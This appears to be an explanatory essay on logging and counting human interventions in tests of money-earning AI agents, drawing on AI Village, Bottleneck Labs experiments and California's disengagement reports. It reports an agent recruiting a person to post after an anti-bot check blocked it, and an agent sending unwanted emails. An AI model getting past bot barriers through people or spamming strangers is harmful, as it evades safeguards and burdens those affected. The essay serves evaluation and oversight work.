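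Most founders now have their own AI tools, so the tester also has to decide whether the teams may use them. If they are banned, the test compares AI with unaided people. Allowing them would show whether an agent working alone does better than a person using the same model, which is what a business owner needs to know. In both cases the tester should publish profit before and after wages, as with compute costs.

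Wages make long comparisons with people expensive. One person working full time for six months puts in about 1,000 hours, which costs $50,000 at $50 an hour, so five one-person teams would cost $250,000 in addition to their starting capital. With small groups, chance can also strongly affect the results. Suppose five agents all fail to make a profit and two of five human teams succeed. If people and agents were equally good, both successes would fall in the human group 22 percent of the time. If four human teams succeeded, all four successes would fall in that group by chance about 2 percent of the time. Five teams and five agents are therefore enough to detect a large difference, but probably not a small one.

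## How to log and count nudges, restarts and other interventions

Repeating a test is of little use if staff helped some of the agents and readers can't tell which. Kapoor and colleagues ask testers to document when, why and how people stepped in. The entry "Discussed pricing with the agent on day 12 to raise sales" covers all three but doesn't show whether the agent was already planning to change its price. The table below gives a fuller entry for an invented agent that sells door signs online.

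| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Time | Day 12, 10:14 |
| Who acted | A member of the tester's staff |
| Who asked | Nobody; the staff member had been reading the sales figures |
| What the agent knew before | It set a price of $20 on day 1 and had not looked at competitors' prices |
| What the person said or did | Wrote "Similar signs sell for about $29" |
| Minutes spent | 2 |
| Whether the rules allowed it | No; they ban advice that the agent hasn't asked for |

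The exact words of a nudge matter because they show how much it left the agent to work out. "Have you looked at other shops' prices?" would leave the agent to find the prices and decide what they mean. Recording who asked for the help lets readers distinguish an agent that sought advice from one that staff rescued.

Staff should copy what the agent knew from its notes before they intervene, because this is the hardest item to reconstruct later. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) similarly argues that, for AI systems in everyday use, information about failures and conditions may be impossible to recover if nobody collects it from the start.

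After a breakdown, the log should also record when the trouble began. If the agent's computer crashes at 3 a.m. and somebody spends 20 minutes restarting it at 9 a.m., the log would otherwise show 20 minutes of help but not that the agent lost more than six hours of trading.

### Automatic messages, restarts and repairs

The regular "continue" messages in Bottleneck Labs' first experiment came from what 褚 calls a heartbeat loop. They were part of the scaffold, not interventions, because nobody decided during the run to send any particular one. The tester should publish their wording and timing with the rest of the set-up. Logging each one separately would make the other entries hard to find, since a message every five minutes adds 288 entries a day. But if a staff member notices that the agent has stopped and decides to type "continue", that is a nudge.

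An automatic message can also contain advice. "Continue, and check that your prices cover your costs" would help an agent that tends to forget its costs. The tester can allow this if every agent gets the same message, but some projects give different models different instructions. In AI Village, for example, AI agents, each with its own computer, pursue real-world goals that staff set. According to Binksmith's *How the AI Village works*, Gemini agents there get extra instructions about clicking, to prevent mistakes they kept making. This makes sense for a project that wants to see what agents can do, but in a ranking it would give one model help that the others didn't get.

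Restarts are harder to classify because it matters what the agent still remembers. If the agent resumes from its latest saved notes, the run continues, but the tester should log when the agent saved them, since it may have forgotten promises it made to customers after that. If it resumes without notes but keeps its shop, stock and accounts, the run still continues, though the agent no longer knows why it made its earlier decisions. If the tester also resets the money or the business, that is a new attempt.

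Losing its notes can even help an agent. During AI Village's merchandise-selling contest, Gemini 2.5 Pro recorded so many software errors in its notes that it came to expect the software to be at fault for its next misclick too. Tekofsky, in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, asks whether a fresh copy of the model would have fallen into the same pattern. A person who deleted those notes before a restart would be correcting the agent's beliefs, which is a form of advice. Staff should therefore restart the agent from the latest automatic save, unedited.

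A repair to the scaffold should restore what the tester promised and add nothing. 褚 reports that when the card system failed in the first Bottleneck Labs experiment, the agent spent three hours persuading a supplier by email to accept a bank transfer. Fixing the card system during the run would have been a repair, whereas giving the agent a second way to pay once staff saw it struggling would have added a new tool. When several agents share a scaffold, the tester should repair it for all of them at the same time and log the version before and after.

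### New models and outside voices

A change of model during a run also needs a log entry. The first goal of AI Village, a project run by AI Digest, was to raise money for charity in April and May 2025. The campaign lasted 38 days, and AI Digest's timeline shows that three of the original four models had left by 24 April, a little over three weeks in. The $1,984 raised is therefore not the result of one fixed group of models. A tester who has to change the model should value the business on that day and report the two periods separately, although the second model will still start with the first one's customers and the effects of its mistakes.

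The log can leave out ordinary customers' remarks, but it needs to include remarks from people who know about the test, whether or not those remarks help the agent. During AI Village's merchandise contest, spectators fooled the agents with stories about surging squirrel stocks, according to an AI-written summary in the timeline. If staff logged only helpful remarks, readers would not know that outsiders had also wasted the agents' time.

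Sometimes the agent itself recruits an outsider. Bottleneck Labs reports that GPT 5.6 Sol got the founder of a patient support group to post about its app, asking him only after an anti-bot check had stopped it from posting. The log should mention his help, because some readers will want to know that a person got the message past a barrier against bots.

### Safety halts

Safety halts belong in a separate list from help. If they count towards the total number of interventions, a tester who wants to report a low total has a reason to wait before stopping an agent that is harming people. For example, if an agent starts sending 40 unwanted emails an hour, staff who wait three hours to see whether it stops by itself might avoid one log entry while the agent sends another 120 emails.

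The separate list should record when the harm began, when staff learned of it and when they stopped it, as well as who was affected and what staff did to put things right. Testers can then show that they acted quickly. Readers can learn little from the number of halts unless they know how closely staff were watching. If Bottleneck Labs had read Qwen 3.8's outgoing mail every hour, it might have halted the agent before strangers complained, but it might also have halted other agents more often.

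A dishonest tester could disguise help as a safety halt, for example by stopping a foolish but harmless order of stock. To prevent this, the entry for each halt should say who outside the business was at risk, because a loss to the business alone doesn't justify a halt. Anything staff tell the agent when they switch it back on also needs its own entry. For example, "Your emails were annoying people, so try adverts" should be logged as a nudge.

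### A 30-day log

Suppose the agent that sells door signs runs for 30 days. It restarts twice, each time after a computer crash. Staff also halt it once while they cancel a batch of unwanted emails, then switch it back on without comment.

| Act | Number | Total staff minutes | Acts of business judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a CAPTCHA | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Signing a form | 2 | 30 | 0 |
| Restarting the agent | 2 | 40 | 0 |
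| Giving a hint about the price | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Imposing a safety halt | 1 | 30 | 0 |
| Total | 12 | 108 | 1 |

A tester could truthfully describe this as 12 acts, 108 minutes or one act of business judgement. If the halt is listed separately, the agent received 11 acts of help over 78 minutes. CAPTCHAs account for half of the 12 acts, but restarts took the most time. The hint took less than 2 percent of the time.

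Yet the hint may account for most of the profit. Suppose each sign costs $18 to make, advertise and deliver. At a price of $20, the agent sells ten a day and makes $20 a day. After the hint on day 12, it charges $28 from day 13 and sells eight a day, but its profit rises to $80 a day. Over the 30 days it makes 12 × $20 + 18 × $80 = $1,680, ignoring sales lost in the crashes. At the old price it would have made $600, so two minutes of advice added $1,080, or 64 percent of the profit.

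That figure is right only if the agent would never have raised the price on its own. If it would have raised it on day 21 anyway, the hint brought the change forward by only eight days and added $480.

The restarts were also essential, because a crashed agent can't sell anything. But staff could restart any agent the same way without knowing anything about signs, while the hint supplied a decision that the test was supposed to measure. A brief intervention can also achieve very little. AI Digest's timeline describes agents that spent two days unable to share a working link to an online form. A human found the right address, but the agents then discovered that they couldn't type in the form in their browser.

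Testers should publish all three totals and the full text of every act of business judgement. They also need to define in advance what counts as one act, because six CAPTCHAs during a single sign-up could count as one act or six. Federal crash reports on self-driving cars have a similar problem. Lin and colleagues point out that several reports may describe the same crash.

### What California learned from counting disengagements

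California counted human interventions in self-driving cars for more than a decade before it stopped. From 2014, companies testing such cars on its public roads had to report their "disengagements" every year. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* defined a disengagement as switching off the autonomous mode because the technology had failed or because safety required the test driver to take over immediately.

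For each disengagement, the company had to report who or what started it, the cause in plain language, the type of road, and whether the car had a driver. It also had to report each car's monthly miles in autonomous mode. These reports contained much of what a good log needs, but the companies' totals were still hard to compare.

One reason was that companies decided for themselves what safety required. Insurance Journal's *Why Safety Numbers on Driverless Cars Don’t Add Up* (2018) warned that companies had "considerable leeway", so one might report an event that another would leave out. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) notes that some companies left out driver takeovers that they later judged unnecessary. Suppose a company's cars disengage 100 times in a million miles, an average of once every 10,000 miles. If the company leaves out 25 of those as unnecessary, the average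 becomes once every 13,333 miles, although the cars drove no better.

That change is larger than the gap between the leading companies in 2019. Waymo's cars averaged 13,219 miles per disengagement and Cruise's 12,221, according to Claims Journal (2020). Cruise did all its California testing in San Francisco, while Waymo also used quieter suburbs, where drivers usually have to step in less often. Companies had to name the type of road for each disengagement but not for the miles they drove, so nobody could calculate a separate rate for city streets. Tesla reported no disengagements, but its cars had made only one autonomous trip, of 12 miles.

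Counting disengagements may also have changed how test drivers behaved. Chris Urmson, then head of the self-driving company Aurora, told Claims Journal that judging companies by their disengagement rate created an "odd incentive", because test drivers would feel pressure not to take over. A tester who counts safety halts against an agent likewise puts staff under pressure not to halt it.

*Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), from California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), describes the reports as a way to understand each company's operations, and the DMV never meant them as a ranking. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that it dropped the reports because they gave no "meaningful safety insights". The same document describes the old rule as covering every deactivation, including routine and precautionary ones, but the text of the rule was narrower. It is unsurprising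 that companies read the rule differently from one another when the regulator itself read it more broadly than it was written.

The new rules took effect on 28 April 2026. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) explains what companies now have to report:

| Report | What it covers |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
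| Immobilisation | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve or drive it |
| Hard braking, during testing only | The car slows by at least 3 metres per second, braking harder than 5 metres per second squared for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph or more |
| Distance | Total miles travelled |
| Crash | The details that the federal government requires |

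All these duties except the one on hard braking also apply to cars in commercial service, which the disengagement reports left out. The braking rule leaves little room for interpretation because it uses measurements. A money-earning test could similarly define an agent as stalled if it has done nothing for, say, 30 minutes while a customer waits for an answer. The immobilisation report must also describe the efforts to move the car before a person took over, and a tester's log should likewise describe what the agent tried before anyone helped it.

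Even a precise count of interventions needs a suitable denominator, such as active hours. Lin and colleagues argue that a system with more opportunities to fail will produce more failures, so evaluators have to measure those opportunities too. An agent that sleeps through most of a run, as Muse did in the second Bottleneck Labs experiment, gives people little reason to intervene. If one agent needs 12 interventions in 300 active hours and another needs 4 in 40, the second has the lower total but needs help every 10 hours on average, compared with every 25 for the first.

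### How AI Village limited human messages

When AI Village began in April 2025, anyone watching could write in the agents' group chat. Spectators helped stuck agents get moving again, sent agents on random quests and sometimes trolled them. Binksmith thinks the early agents needed the help because they were so bad at using computers and deciding what to do. Later models could work without it, so the project closed the chat to outsiders.

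Staff now usually send one to four steering messages a week, besides the message that sets the goal. They may pause the agents to fix the scaffold, or explain something they forgot to put in the instructions. If the agents misread a goal, staff sometimes correct them and sometimes wait to see how far the agents will stray. Outsiders can still email the agents, but the agents often ignore the messages.

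The number of steering messages understates how much people do. Agents need permission before they contact a real person, unless that person wrote to them first, and staff approve only messages they expect to be of substantial value to the recipient. A money-earning test would have to log each refusal as a veto. Staff can also help an agent through other agents. In 2025 they repaired Gemini 2.5 Pro's computer and talked to it until it felt better. The next year, according to AI Village's *Saving Gemini*, staff did no repairs themselves but asked the other agents to help it, and let them take over its computer on request.

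The rate also depends on how much the agents run. When Binksmith described the rules, more than 15 agents were running for 20 hours a week, or at least 300 agent-hours, so four messages meant at most one for every 75 agent-hours. Kozobarich's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* gives a later figure of 27 agents running for eight hours a day. Over five days, that is 1,080 agent-hours, so the same four messages would be one for every 270. The agents would look more than three times as independent even if staff behaved as before.

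It is hard to tell how closing the chat affected the results. The agents raised about $2,000 for charity in 2025 but only $510 in 2026, although the newer models were much more capable. Tekofsky, in *More capable AI, less money raised*, attributes the drop mainly to a loss of human interest, since people following the agents had been the main donors. Interest fell partly because people could no longer join in after the chat closed, and partly because AI fundraisers had become less of a novelty. Spectators had therefore both helped the agents and donated money, so a log of their advice would have captured only part of what they contributed.

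Agents also achieved some results without spectators in the chat. Later in 2025, they recruited 39 people for an experiment, and one agent gained 98 newsletter subscribers in a week, though the project's followers often served as their audience. The models, goals and running hours had also changed, so Tekofsky calls the project an existence proof rather than a controlled experiment.

Even the date when the project closed the chat to viewers is unclear. Binksmith says viewers could write in it until August 2025, while Tekofsky says the project closed it partway through the merchandise contest, which AI Digest's timeline places between 26 June and mid-July. Claude Opus 4 won that contest with a profit of $126, but without the exact date, readers can't tell how much of it came after the chat closed. A dated log of rule changes would have recorded when that happened.

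### What published logs can settle

A complete log can show what people told an agent, whether the rules allowed it and what the agent did next. It may also show that the agent already had the same idea. If the sign seller had written "raise price to $28 tomorrow" in its notes on day 11, the hint on day 12 would deserve much less credit.

Reading such logs takes a lot of work. The seven agents in Bottleneck Labs' second experiment used their tools 27,053 times, and Kapoor and colleagues warn that the record of one long task can reach hundreds of millions of tokens. They use software to search their logs but don't consider the search complete, so they publish the logs for others to examine. AI Village has also released more than a year of its agents' records to researchers.

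Outsiders reading the log can't see an intervention that the tester never recorded, such as a phone call to a supplier. Lin and colleagues note that the organisation running a system usually has the best information about it but may also have an interest in the result. A tester can make omissions easier to detect by sending each entry to an outside body as soon as it is made, and by letting that body compare the log with bank statements and email records.

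Readers also can't work out how much a nudge helped by comparing runs with and without nudges, because staff are more likely to advise an agent in trouble. The advised agents might earn less on average even if every piece of advice helped. According to 褚, some readers dismissed Bottleneck Labs' first experiment as an advert because it was a single run with nothing to compare it with.

Matched runs would solve this problem. In a simulation, the tester could pause the sign business on day 12, copy it many times and give the hint to a random half of the copies. The other half would get a neutral message of similar length, such as "Staff looked at the shop today", in case any contact prompts an agent to review its plans. All the copies would share a history, model and scaffold, so the difference in average final profit between the two halves would estimate the hint's effect.

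The more profits vary, the more runs the test needs. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a real difference d at the usual 5 percent significance level, each group needs about 16 × (s/d)² runs, where s is the standard deviation of profit. If s is $1,000 and the hint is worth $1,080, each group needs 14 runs. If the hint is worth only $540, each group needs 55.

A tester can't copy a real business along with its customers, but can start many small ones on the same day. Whenever a staff member wants to give an agent advice, they write it down, and a coin toss decides whether the agent receives it. This would measure the effect of the advice staff want to give, when they want to give it. Safety halts should never depend on the coin toss. With a stake of $1,000 per business, 28 runs would tie up $28,000 and 110 runs $110,000, so testers will probably have to measure the smaller effects in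 simulations.
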